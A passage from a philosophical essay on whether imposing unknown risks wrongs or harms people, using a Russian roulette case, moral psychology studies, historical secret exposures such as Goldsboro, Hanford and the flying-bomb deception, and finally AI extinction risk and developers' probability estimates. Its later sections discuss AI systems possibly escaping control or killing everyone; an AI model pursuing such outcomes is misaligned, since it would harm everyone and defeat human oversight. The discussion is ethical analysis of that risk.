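The evidence about ordinary wrongs is also mixed. An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a study in which participants named acts they considered wrong and rated them in several ways. Ratings of injustice mattered far more than ratings of harm to how wrong the acts seemed. The same was true when Americans and Greeks rated ten acts chosen by the researchers. This fits the view that the shooter wronged the sleeper without harming her, since it seems unjust to risk someone else's life. Royzman and Borislow argue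 that people also recognize the reverse, a harm that is not wrong. If so, people can distinguish harm from wrongness when they have reason to, even if they often confuse the two.

### Condemning what could have happened

People may also accept that an act did no harm but condemn it because it could have done some. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, by Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), tests this idea on a case that Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues had used. They had told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was not OK, and many still said so after they ran out of reasons. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and took it as evidence that feelings rather than reasons drive moral judgment.

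People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because he could have killed someone. Stanley and colleagues suggest that people may condemn Julie and Mark for a similar reason. The researchers made Julie and Mark first cousins and added a story about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a donated body. Among the 238 participants, those who thought it more likely that an act could have had harmful consequences tended to judge it more wrong. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for Jennifer.

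People who already disapprove of an act might exaggerate its danger, which could produce a correlation. So Stanley and colleagues had another 636 people read one of the two stories, followed by a short list. Some read three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read three harmless ways the story could have been different, such as the trip being to Switzerland. On average, those who read about possible harms rated the cousins' act 5.04 for wrongness, compared with 4.57 in the other group, and Jennifer's act 6.46, compared with 6.11.

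This gives some support to Maheshwari's everyday explanation, that the shooter acted wrongly because she could have killed the sleeper. But the effects are small, and people who read only the neutral list already gave Jennifer 6.11 out of 7. They may have thought of the risks themselves, or just been disgusted. In the same paper, disgust predicted judgments of wrongness more strongly than perceived risk did in both stories.

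Anyone who tests the roulette case will have to check that people accept its details. Stanley and colleagues report that most participants in Royzman, Kim and Leeman's *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) did not believe that the siblings' night together had left their relationship unharmed. People reading the roulette case may likewise doubt that the sleeper will never find out, or that someone who plays Russian roulette on her housemate will stop after one round. They would then be judging a different case, with a frightened victim or a continuing danger.

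### The kind of person who would do it

People can approve of an act and still think badly of the person who does it. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Eric Uhlmann and others about someone who wants to kill one person to save several. Participants judged his character harshly even when they thought the killing was right. In a related study, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they judged neither request wrong.

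Uhlmann, David Pizarro and other psychologists think that judgments of character help people predict how someone will behave in other situations. In the roulette case, we know that the shooter never plays again, but her willingness to play once is still alarming evidence about what she might do next. People may therefore be reacting partly to a future danger that the case excludes.

A person's character can also affect how people describe the act itself. Kupfer and colleagues report a study in which a driver causes an accident while speeding home to hide either cocaine or an anniversary present. The driving and the accident are the same, but people thought the driver with the cocaine was more reckless or selfish. So if we describe the shooter as a bored sadist, readers may judge the trigger pull itself more harshly, even though the gun and the odds are the same. Smith's example of a shooter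 who plays only for a slice of toast is useful here because she seems less cruel but her game still seems wrong.

People may also condemn the game partly because they find it repellent to point a revolver at a sleeping woman's head and pull the trigger, which is the same movement with a live round, a blank or a toy. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) measured how much people disliked seeing others in pain and how much they disliked performing harmless but unpleasant actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Across four experiments, dislike of the actions better predicted how strongly people condemned harmful behaviour in moral dilemmas. In a fifth, the nature of the action and the suffering people expected from it both made a large difference.

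### An experiment with the sleeper

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures judgments of harm, wrong and fault separately in the roulette case. An experiment could compare the basic case with three variants. In the first, the shooter has unknowingly loaded a blank, and no live rounds were available. In the second, there is no shooter, but a storm gives a tree a one-in-six chance of killing the sleeper. In the third, the shooter fires at a pile of pillows, mistaking it for the housemate, who is abroad. Each participant would read one version and rate how bad it was that this happened. The table shows how the ratings should compare with those for the basic case.

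| What people are responding to | Unnoticed blank | Storm | Pillows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger to the sleeper | Lower | Same | Lower |
| A duty owed to her, given the shooter's evidence | Same | Lower | Lower |
| The shooter's fault | Same | Lower | Same |

Bowen's Safety Condition predicts lower ratings for all three variants, because the storm variant involves no breach of duty and in the other two the sleeper could not easily have died.

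Participants would then answer more specific questions. Is the sleeper worse off than if she had been left alone? Who, if anyone, deserves an apology? What can we learn about the shooter from the episode? They should answer the same questions about a stranger who secretly naps in someone's bed and about a falling branch that breaks a walker's leg. A participant who says the nap left the bed's owner worse off may be using those words to express disapproval, and we should then give less weight to the same answer about the sleeper.

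At the end, participants could see all the versions together, as in Kneer and Machery's studies, to show which differences in their judgments they still endorsed. The experiment would need about 300 people for each version to reliably detect a difference as small as the one Stanley and colleagues found for the cousins.

### Can an experiment discredit the intuition?

Even a clear result would not settle whether the sleeper was harmed. Most people could be mistaken about that, and a good argument can justify disagreeing with them. But learning what causes a reaction can give us reason to trust it more or less. For example, people blame Jenny less because her partner later touched some other hot metal, which should trouble anyone who relies on intuitions about blame.

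Greene (2017) is suspicious of intuitions about unusual hypothetical cases in which actions don't have their normal consequences. He thinks these intuitions can give "the right answers to the wrong questions". Shooting at sleepers usually hurts them, and the revulsion we learned from such facts may persist when a philosopher tells us that the chamber was empty. Sunstein (2005), in *Moral heuristics*, argues more generally that people use moral rules of thumb that usually work well but sometimes produce serious errors, including in the regulation of risk. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, is more optimistic. He cites neuroscience research which suggests that our emotional responses come from a flexible learning system rather than from automatic "button-pushing" reactions. If so, an intuition about the shooter may reflect much sound experience with dangerous people.

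Greene's worry does not seem to undermine the judgment that the shooter acted wrongly. She did not know that the chamber was empty, so it is reasonable to judge her by what usually happens when people act this way. The worry is a bigger problem for the claim that she harmed the sleeper, because that claim is about how the sleeper's life actually went, which depended on the chamber being empty.

Smith's game with 100,000 revolvers is even more vulnerable. The odds of killing the sleeper are tiny, but the shooter still points a gun at her head, and people's aversion to that might be about as strong whatever the odds. We could test this by replacing the revolvers with a button on a phone. When someone presses it, a computer picks a number from 1 to 600,000, and the sleeper dies only if it picks 13. Her death would be as improbable as before and, in Smith's sense, just as normal. If people objected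 much less to the button, their objection to the original game would probably be a reaction to the gun.

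## Secret exposures and a nuclear near-accident: whole populations that did not know

Governments have sometimes put thousands of people in danger without telling them. Three well-documented cases are a bomber's accidental release of two hydrogen bombs over North Carolina, American radiation research on people who knew nothing about it, and a British deception that steered German flying bombs away from central London. Nobody in these cases pointed a gun at anyone's head, so if the people exposed seem to have a complaint, our revulsion at guns cannot explain why. The people in charge had much more serious purposes than the shooter, and some left records of what they thought they owed those at risk.

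### Two hydrogen bombs over North Carolina

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two multi-megaton hydrogen bombs. Three crewmen died, but neither bomb detonated. The United States kept armed bombers in the air at the time so it could strike quickly in a war with the Soviet Union.

Parker Jones, who supervised the nuclear weapons safety department at Sandia National Laboratories, assessed the accident in a 1969 memo. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* gives its title as "How I Learned to Mistrust the H Bomb". The public learned of the memo only in 2013, after the writer Eric Schlosser came across it while researching a book. Connecticut Public (2013) quotes Jones's conclusion that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe.

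The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes a report by Sandia engineers, who examined both bombs soon after the crash. As the plane came apart, it pulled safety pins out of one bomb, which began the sequence that prepares it to explode. This bomb landed almost intact, but its arming switch was set to "safe" and worked as designed. The other bomb fell without a working parachute, so its high-voltage battery never came on. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts, so the bomb could not detonate.

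According to an early version of the National Security Archive's summary, reproduced in Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014), the second bomb could have detonated if the contacts had survived. The Archive updated its page two days after posting it, and now describes that bomb as "not close to detonation". It still treats the first bomb as a narrow escape, partly because the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion.

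Calling an accident "close" can mean that few safeguards remained or that a detonation was likely. Jones was counting safeguards, and for the first bomb one remained. But a single safeguard may be very reliable, and nobody knew the odds that this one would fail. In the late 1960s, officials adopted a standard that limited the annual risk of an accidental detonation to one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. By the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts had found that they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident. So even if people have a right against risks above some threshold, the residents of Goldsboro could not have shown that the government had crossed it.

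Bowen's Safety Condition requires us to decide whether the switch could easily have failed, but not to give a probability. Smith's theory is less favourable to the residents. If the bomb had exploded, investigators would have wanted to know why the plane broke up and why the switch failed, so the explosion would have been an abnormal outcome, more like a fatal toaster fire than a death from roulette.

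Officials knew they were taking a risk. A Sandia study in 1959 described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because a weapon always ready for use could not be perfectly safe. It also warned that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war, which would have endangered far more people than those near the crash. Residents knew about the crash, but not how much had depended on one switch. According to the Guardian article that Kelly quotes in *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, the government repeatedly denied that safety flaws had ever put American lives in jeopardy.

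Nobody acted from malice or singled out Goldsboro. But the flights were a standing practice, whereas the shooter plays only once. In the 1970s, senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, they could keep studying the problem and improve the stockpile gradually. Years without an explosion are some evidence of safety, just as a few clicks are some evidence that a revolver is unloaded, but those clicks would not entitle the shooter to keep playing.

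After the crash, the engineers recommended the quick removal of the cords that had pulled out the safety pins, a change already under way. The nearby town of Eureka has a roadside marker headed "Nuclear Mishap". Nobody seems to have offered the residents an apology or payment, which fits the view that carelessness creates no obligation to people it does not injure. But the government denied there had been any danger, so it could hardly apologize for it, and we can infer little from its silence about what it owed.

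### Radioactive breakfasts and an official apology

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fed breakfast food containing traces of radioactive iron and calcium to pupils at the Fernald School, an institution for children with intellectual disabilities. The pupils are one of the clearest examples of wronged research subjects in the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* (1995). This official committee identified about 4,000 radiation experiments that the US government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. It found that most used small amounts of radioactive material as tracers to follow processes in the body, and probably did not injure anyone.

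The committee had to decide what the government owed to people whom researchers had used without their knowledge but not injured. It concluded that such people "were wronged even if they were not harmed", because it is wrong to use people as a mere means without their consent. The committee recommended a personal apology where the evidence was clear, but was not persuaded that money was a fitting remedy. It recommended both a personal apology and money for people physically injured by nontherapeutic experiments.

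We would expect this conclusion from someone who thinks the shooter wronged the sleeper without harming her. But the committee meant physical or "material" harm, so Placani could accept what it said and add that the researchers harmed the pupils' dignity. The committee also objected to the use of people, which need not involve any risk. The researchers would have used the pupils in the same way if they had secretly tested a harmless dye on them. In this respect the pupils are more like the owner of the bed in which a stranger secretly naps than like the sleeper.

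The committee made an exception to its view about money for eighteen hospital patients whom researchers had injected with plutonium. Officials had kept the injections secret to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. The committee recommended paying the patients' families even where it could not point to an injury, because the secrecy had kept the patients from seeking redress while they were alive. According to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the government settled with all sixteen families who came forward. The sleeper's ignorance likewise prevents her from complaining. If the shooter hides what she did, the sleeper may also have a complaint about the concealment.

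All the members agreed that unwitting subjects had been wronged, but three did not support recommending an apology to those who were unhurt. Some worried that apologizing to only some of the people who saw themselves as victims would cause resentment. Others pointed to the poor records, or to the many people whom researchers had used without consent in studies that did not involve radiation. These doubts concern whether an apology would be wise or fair, so they are not evidence that the only thing wrong was the researchers' character.

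An apology also requires telling people what happened. The committee recommended notifying former subjects for health reasons only if, among other conditions, the radiation had raised their remaining lifetime risk of fatal cancer by at least one in a thousand and early treatment would help. It found nobody who qualified. It noted that notification could cause anxiety, expense and stigma, but some former subjects and their families thought the government should tell everyone it had wronged.

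President Clinton apologized publicly to all the subjects, and his administration considered this sufficient for most of them. It agreed to give information to people who asked, but the names of most subjects were unknown. Many people therefore received an apology without knowing it was meant for them. The shooter would face a similar choice, because she cannot apologize to the sleeper in person without frightening her.

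### Radioactive iodine over Hanford

A secret release from the plutonium factory at Hanford, Washington, is closer to the roulette case because officials endangered people without making them research subjects. The Air Force wanted to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants, so in December 1949 workers dissolved uranium fuel that had cooled for only sixteen days, rather than the common 90 to 100, and left off the equipment that normally removed most of the iodine from the exhaust. About 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine went up the smokestack. According to the committee's account of this "Green Run," bad weather kept the plume over the local area for several days. Readings on vegetation reached 400 times the level then permitted for permanent contamination.

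A draft memo by the committee's staff, *An Analysis of the Green Run* (1994), put the exposed population at roughly 100,000. Nobody warned these people, although staying indoors might have reduced their exposure. The government kept the release secret until 1986, when it published thousands of pages about Hanford in response to requests from activists.

The committee accepted that national security could justify keeping the test's purpose secret, but it distinguished this from hiding the danger. Officials might have been able to warn people without explaining what the test was for. The Army also tested prototype radiological weapons in Utah from 1949 to 1952. Mark Goodman, who studied the releases, found that the Army hid these tests from nearby residents mainly to avoid alarming them, rather than for security.

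The committee thought the Green Run was unlikely to have directly harmed members of the public, but that was partly luck. Nobody yet knew that people absorb radioactive iodine mainly through milk from cows that graze on contaminated pasture. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk "negligible" afterwards but reported that his safety staff would resist a repetition. Jack Healy, who had decided to go ahead, later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known about the milk. On an evidence-relative view, we cannot hold the unknown danger against them, but we can ask whether they allowed enough for how little they knew.

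The committee mainly criticised what happened after people found out. It concluded that the health risks of the secret releases had been negligible in retrospect, but that the secrecy had deprived residents of "peace of mind". The American Institute of Physics (1995) quotes a similar judgment that the radiation programmes in general probably did less physical harm than the secrecy and later dishonesty did. This fits Maheshwari's view that risk harms people only through its effects. One farmer told the committee about a "death mile" near Hanford where, he said, every family had thyroid problems, disabled children or cancer. The committee doubted that any federally funded study could now reassure people like him.

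But someone who lived near Hanford and died in 1970 never lost any peace of mind over the release. Lynne Stembridge, who directed a local campaign group, told the committee that there had been no warning and no informed consent, and that the release was as unethical as the medical experiments. Her complaint applies to that resident too. The committee did not recommend individual apologies for the release, and it favoured extending compensation to more exposed populations only if new evidence showed a comparable burden of cancer. It may have been right that the residents were not used as the Fernald pupils were, but the sleeper's complaint seems closer to Stembridge's than to the farmer's.

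### Moving the flying bombs

In June 1944, Germany began firing flying bombs at London. British officials believed the target was Charing Cross, in central London, but on average the bombs were landing about four miles short, in Dulwich. The Germans relied on spies to tell them where the bombs fell, many of whom were working for the British. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee responsible for home defence, proposed that these double agents choose which real explosions to report so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten their range. More bombs would then fall on London's less built-up south-eastern outskirts.

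In *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, Burri (2014) reconstructs the decision from Cabinet papers. Officials estimated that moving the average point of impact six miles further south-east would save 1,600 lives a month, while letting it move to Charing Cross would kill another 500. Ministers rejected the plan on 28 July, with Winston Churchill absent. They thought their position "would be indefensible" if the public found out. In August, with Churchill present, they told officials to keep the bombs from moving towards the centre and allowed them, within limits, to encourage the Germans' mistake. The average point of impact eventually moved to Beckenham, eight miles from Charing Cross, which suggests that officials carried out something like the original plan.

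This resembles the game in which the shooter endangers the sleeper to save a hostage, except that some of the people endangered died. By the end of March 1945, Germany's flying bombs and rockets had killed almost 9,000 civilians in the London area. Unlike the sleeper, people south-east of Dulwich knew they were in danger, but they did not know that their own government was trying to increase it. The *additional* risk was pure for those whom the bombs missed and who never learned of the deception.

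Burri objects to describing the choice, as many philosophers do, as one between letting bombs fall on central London and actively diverting them. She points out that most were already falling short, and that sending the Germans accurate reports would have been just as active as deceiving them. She thinks the ministers had a better reason to hesitate, because a government owes protection equally to all its citizens. Anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons in the countryside also moved some danger onto other people, but those people remained safer than Londoners, whereas the deception singled out one group to bear the worst of the attack.

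Burri nevertheless thinks that redirecting the bombs could have been justified if the government had then worked as hard to stop them as it should have if they had threatened the larger number of people. Londoners in the worst-hit areas doubted that it was working that hard. One complained in a letter to a newspaper that the attacks would stop if Whitehall, the seat of government, were in Kent. Churchill protested in February 1945 that the Air Ministry was not trying as hard as it would if bombs were falling near Whitehall. The shooter in the roulette case has no corresponding duty, because once the gun has clicked, there is no further danger from which the shooter could protect the sleeper.

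The ministers' worry about defending their decision fits Kumar's view that we wrong people when we fail to treat them as people we owe a justification. They raised this worry before anyone could know whom the redirected bombs would hit, so it did not depend on the outcome. They may have been thinking of their careers, though Burri notes that wartime censorship made discovery unlikely for a long time. The papers are now public, but no apology or compensation for the deception seems to have followed. Burri allows that a government may owe compensation to people it harms even when it acts permissibly. But paying the right families would have been very hard, because nobody could say where a particular bomb would otherwise have landed.

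### One sleeper and many

As with the chemical dumped in the river, a small risk to each of many people can make it likely that somebody is hurt. The radiation committee estimated that experiments with radioactive iodine had exposed about 500 people, mainly children, to more than minimal risk, and that the group could expect 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer. If the cases were independent, there was about a 73 percent chance of at least one.

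| People exposed | Risk to one person | Would one event hurt many of them? | Chance of hurting anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sleeper | 1 in 6 | There is only one | 1 in 6 |
| Residents near Goldsboro | Unknown | Yes | Unknown, but little higher than for one resident |
| The iodine subjects | About 1 in 385, on average | No | About 73 percent |
| Londoners south-east of Dulwich | Well below 1 in 6 | Only those near the same bomb | Practically certain |

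There was also about a 27 percent chance that the experiments caused no cancer among the iodine subjects, and because thyroid cancer has other causes, nobody may ever know whether they caused any. It would be strange if a child's complaint depended on whether another child had become ill. The committee treated unwitting subjects as wronged whether or not they were harmed, so it could recognize each subject's complaint without finding out who, if anyone, had been injured.

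At Goldsboro, either nobody would be hurt or an explosion would kill a great many people at once. The number of people in danger made the possible disaster much worse, but it did not increase any one resident's risk. A resident would have just as strong a complaint about her own exposure if she had no neighbours for miles. When she has neighbours, more people have such a complaint, and the government has a much stronger reason to prevent the accident.

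How the people at risk were chosen also matters. The committee treated unjust selection as a separate ground for an apology, even where the subjects had consented. The Fernald pupils lived in an institution, and the Londoners whom the deception endangered lived on what Burri describes as the poorer side of the river, away from most politicians' homes. Both groups could ask why the danger fell on them in particular. The residents of Goldsboro could object to the flights, but nobody had chosen their town for the crash.

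## People who do not know about the risks of AI

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that governments were letting private AI companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Fortune (2026) reports that he called this "a total dereliction of duty". A machine-written summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As attributes to him a version even closer to the sleeper's case, in which the companies play "without our permission", like someone who comes into your home and holds a gun to your children.

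People have used the comparison since at least 2023. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and cites Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) and Russell (2024) as having used it. Some of the companies' own researchers now talk in similar terms. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.

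The roulette case may help us decide whether people who have never heard of the danger from AI have a complaint against those who think they are creating that danger. We cannot learn from the case how dangerous AI is.

### How many people do not know

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed adults in 25 countries in early 2025. *AI awareness around the world* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34 percent had heard or read a lot about AI, 47 percent a little and 14 percent nothing at all. In India and Kenya, fewer than half had heard even a little. A median gives every country the same weight, so we can't calculate a number of people from these figures. But India has about a billion adults, so several hundred million people there may not have heard of AI by then.

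That number has probably fallen. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a newer Pew survey of 37 countries that found growing awareness of AI. In the United States, 96 percent of adults had heard at least a little about AI by February 2026, and 48 percent had heard a lot (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

However, people can know about AI without knowing that some of its developers think it might kill them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people learned only in September that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, though one person can view a post several times. Pew asked about awareness of AI in general, and there seems to be no comparable international figure for awareness of catastrophic risk.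 We also can't infer one from people's feelings about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Some of the adults who felt positive may know about the danger and think it worth accepting, while others may never have heard of it.

Infants cannot know about the risks of AI, however much publicity the risks get, and more than 100 million babies are born every year. People with severe dementia cannot know either. An adult who has heard the warnings and dismisses them is less like the sleeping person and more like someone who is awake and sees the gun but thinks it is a toy.

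### Sharing the danger

Unlike the shooter, who risked only her housemate's life and did it for fun, AI developers would die along with everyone else in the worst case, and they say they are trying to help. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders they had started the company largely to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

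Suppose the shooter puts her own head against the sleeper's, so that one bullet would kill them both, and pulls the trigger. She no longer treats the sleeper's life as mattering less than her own, which makes the act less insulting. But she has agreed to the risk and the sleeper has not, so the sleeper still seems to have a complaint. A serious purpose would weaken that complaint without removing it, as in the hostage case.

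The developers and their investors also stand to gain more than most people. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November 2026. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) observes that "Nobody can buy out of the downside", although investors can buy the upside.

Some developers say the race would go on without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) attributes this view to Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI. If he is right, on the counterfactual account he may not be harming anyone by taking part. But the first of Bowen's two hitmen could say the same about each of her victims, and she still wronged them.

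A developer has a better defence if it makes the race safer, as someone might join a game of Russian roulette to remove some of the bullets. People disagree about whether any company does this, and a company that does may also have other reasons for staying in the race. According to City AM, Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead.

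### Disputed odds

The shooter could work out her odds by counting chambers, but nobody has built a superintelligence before, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk. The published figures are only particular people's levels of confidence. In the table, Hubinger's estimate comes from Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Amodei's from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and the rest from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

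| Person | Role | Estimate of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% within ten years |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of modern AI | 10–20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99% |
| Yann LeCun | Founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

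These figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different outcomes. Hubinger's figure is for human extinction, but as Axios points out, other figures include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei gave his 25 percent as the chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Still, several are close to the one-in-six chance in the roulette case.

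*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. Even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 5 percent for all 24 risks and above 10 percent for five of them. Others think the fear of extinction is misplaced. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more concerned that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others.

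If people's rights depend on the evidence available to those who endanger them, two companies could build equally dangerous systems and people would have a complaint against only one of them. If LeCun, who runs an AI company himself, has examined the evidence carefully and reasonably concluded that the danger is negligible, he is like the man at the party who mistook a live gun for a toy. Amodei can't offer that defence, because he thinks the danger may well be real.

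On Alexander and Ferzan's view, a developer who never thought about extinction would not be culpable at all, while the developers who warn the public would be the most culpable. Judging developers by the evidence they have avoids this awkward result. So many researchers in the field are worried about the danger that any developer now has reason to look into it, and one who refuses to is careless.

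On Smith's theory, whether people have a right against a risk of catastrophe can depend on whether the catastrophe would need a special explanation. Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that its goals are ones people would want it to have. If nobody knows how to do this, failure would hardly be surprising. Extinction would then be more like a death from Russian roulette than a fatal toaster fire, and people could have a right against the risk even if its probability were very low.

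### A game that is not over

The sleeper's risk ended when the gun failed to fire, but the risk from AI is ongoing. Nobody can yet call it a pure risk for people alive today, because it may still cause the harm it threatens, and people who don't know about it may find out. For someone who died last year without hearing of it, any risk she faced is over, but it was probably small. Hubinger says that the risk from present models is low and that he is worried about the systems they may help to build.

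So it may be more accurate to say that the developers are still assembling the revolver. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, they are not yet culpable for this risk if they can still prevent the harm by will alone. But a company that stops its own work cannot make its rivals stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing towards self-improving AI risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. If preventing the harm requires rules to hold back its competitors, a company can no longer prevent it by will alone.

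People who learn of the risk now can also act on it by protesting, voting or declining to work for the companies, whereas the sleeper, if told the next morning, could only have been upset. This gives developers and governments a reason to inform people about the risk. The shooter did not have that reason to tell the sleeper after the gun failed to fire.

After an extinction, there would also be nobody left to pay or receive compensation. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from even a smaller catastrophe. If developers owe people anything for the risk, they should therefore provide it before the outcome is known.

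### If the systems were never dangerous

Suppose researchers prove fifty years from now that no system of this kind could have killed everyone. Developers who thought there was a 10 percent chance that their system would kill everyone would then resemble Beth, who fired a blank believing it was live. They would have endangered nobody in this way, but gone ahead without knowing that. If Beth was at fault, so were they, unless the expected benefits gave them a good enough reason.

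This assumes that the developers believe their own warnings. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence, because companies selling shares have to disclose what could go wrong, and Anthropic devoted 93 pages to such risks. Hubinger's statement is better evidence, because he volunteered a figure and said that he and his colleagues "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. Axios notes that many people took this for marketing, weeks before the company sold its shares. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story.

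If the warnings were insincere, the developers would be more like someone who waves a toy gun and tells everyone it is loaded. The people he frightened would have a complaint, but those who never heard him would not. People who do not know about AI risk therefore have a complaint only if the developers are at least partly sincere or the danger is real.

### Eighty million deaths' worth of harm

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive. If risk is a harm in itself, Bowen's crude measure gives:

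0.01 × 8 billion deaths = 80 million deaths' worth of harm

This is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War, and on this view AI would have done as much harm as those deaths even if it killed no one. At Hubinger's 10 percent, the figure would be 800 million. It would be bizarre to tell a historian in 2100 that a harm on this scale took place in the 2020s but left no one injured, bereaved or even aware of it. The magnitude problem was a sign that adding risk harm to ordinary harm is a mistake, and the mistake is more obvious when 8 billion people are at risk.

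The *expected* number of deaths is also 80 million, which is reason enough to prevent the risk even if the risk itself is harmless. The dispute is over whether those 80 million expected deaths should still count once the danger has passed.

People who think risk is itself a harm can also dispute the total. Zhou holds that only unwanted risks are harmful, so infants and anyone else with no desire about the matter would not count. If Bowen is right that such a desire matters only when people want to avoid risk for its own sake, the total could be close to zero. Placani could say that developers insult people without harming them in proportion to the odds. Finkelstein holds that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. If AI also has a 1 percent chance of doubling everyone's remaining years, by the same arithmetic everyone has already gained as much as they have lost.

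Maheshwari's view, that risk harms people only through its effects, gives almost the opposite result. A farmer who has never heard of AI has not been harmed so far, while someone who read Coxon's post and couldn't sleep has been. On this view, the warnings may have done more harm so far than the risk. That is no objection to giving them, since people may be better off worried and able to act. But if Maheshwari is right, we can't explain the farmer's complaint by pointing to any harm she has suffered.

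### Consent, justification and blame

If imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them, the farmer may have a complaint even though she has lost nothing. Her simplest complaint is that nobody asked her. DMNews makes this point about Anthropic's prospectus. The law required the company to warn potential shareholders, but DMNews writes that "Nobody asked the rest of us".

Yet a requirement to get everyone's consent would be impossible to meet. Babies can't consent, and a single refusal would stop the technology for everyone. The same rule would prohibit power stations and air travel, which brings back the paralysis problem. Kumar's view requires only that developers be able to justify their actions to each person at risk. They can owe the farmer a justification even if she will never ask for one, just as the shooter owed one to the sleeper.

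Governments might accept a risk on their citizens' behalf, which is presumably why Russell directs his criticism at them. But the leading American companies answer mainly to American authorities, and most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 55 percent of people in Pew's survey trusted their own country to regulate AI, while 48 percent had little or no trust in the United States to regulate it. BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds* reports that 89 percent of respondents in India trusted their own country. The Indian government may deserve that trust, but it has limited power over a laboratory in San Francisco. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly concludes that the people most vulnerable to AI have little recourse against those responsible.

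If the only thing wrong is a fault in the developers, they owe the farmer nothing in particular. We may blame them for recklessness, and blame governments for failing to restrain them, but someone who knows all about AI has as much standing to do so as the farmer. The blame would be the same whether 14 percent of people had never heard of AI or everyone had heard of it. This seems to leave something out, because most of us would think that keeping the danger secret from the people who would bear it was a further wrong to them, as it was near Hanford.

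### Surgery without asking the patient

The developers' best defence is that the shooter's victim had nothing to gain, whereas everyone could gain a great deal from AI. Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette. A world without superintelligence is also unsafe, since about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and he thinks superintelligence might cure both.

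He begins with a simple calculation. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. By this measure, even Hubinger's and Amodei's estimates are easily low enough.

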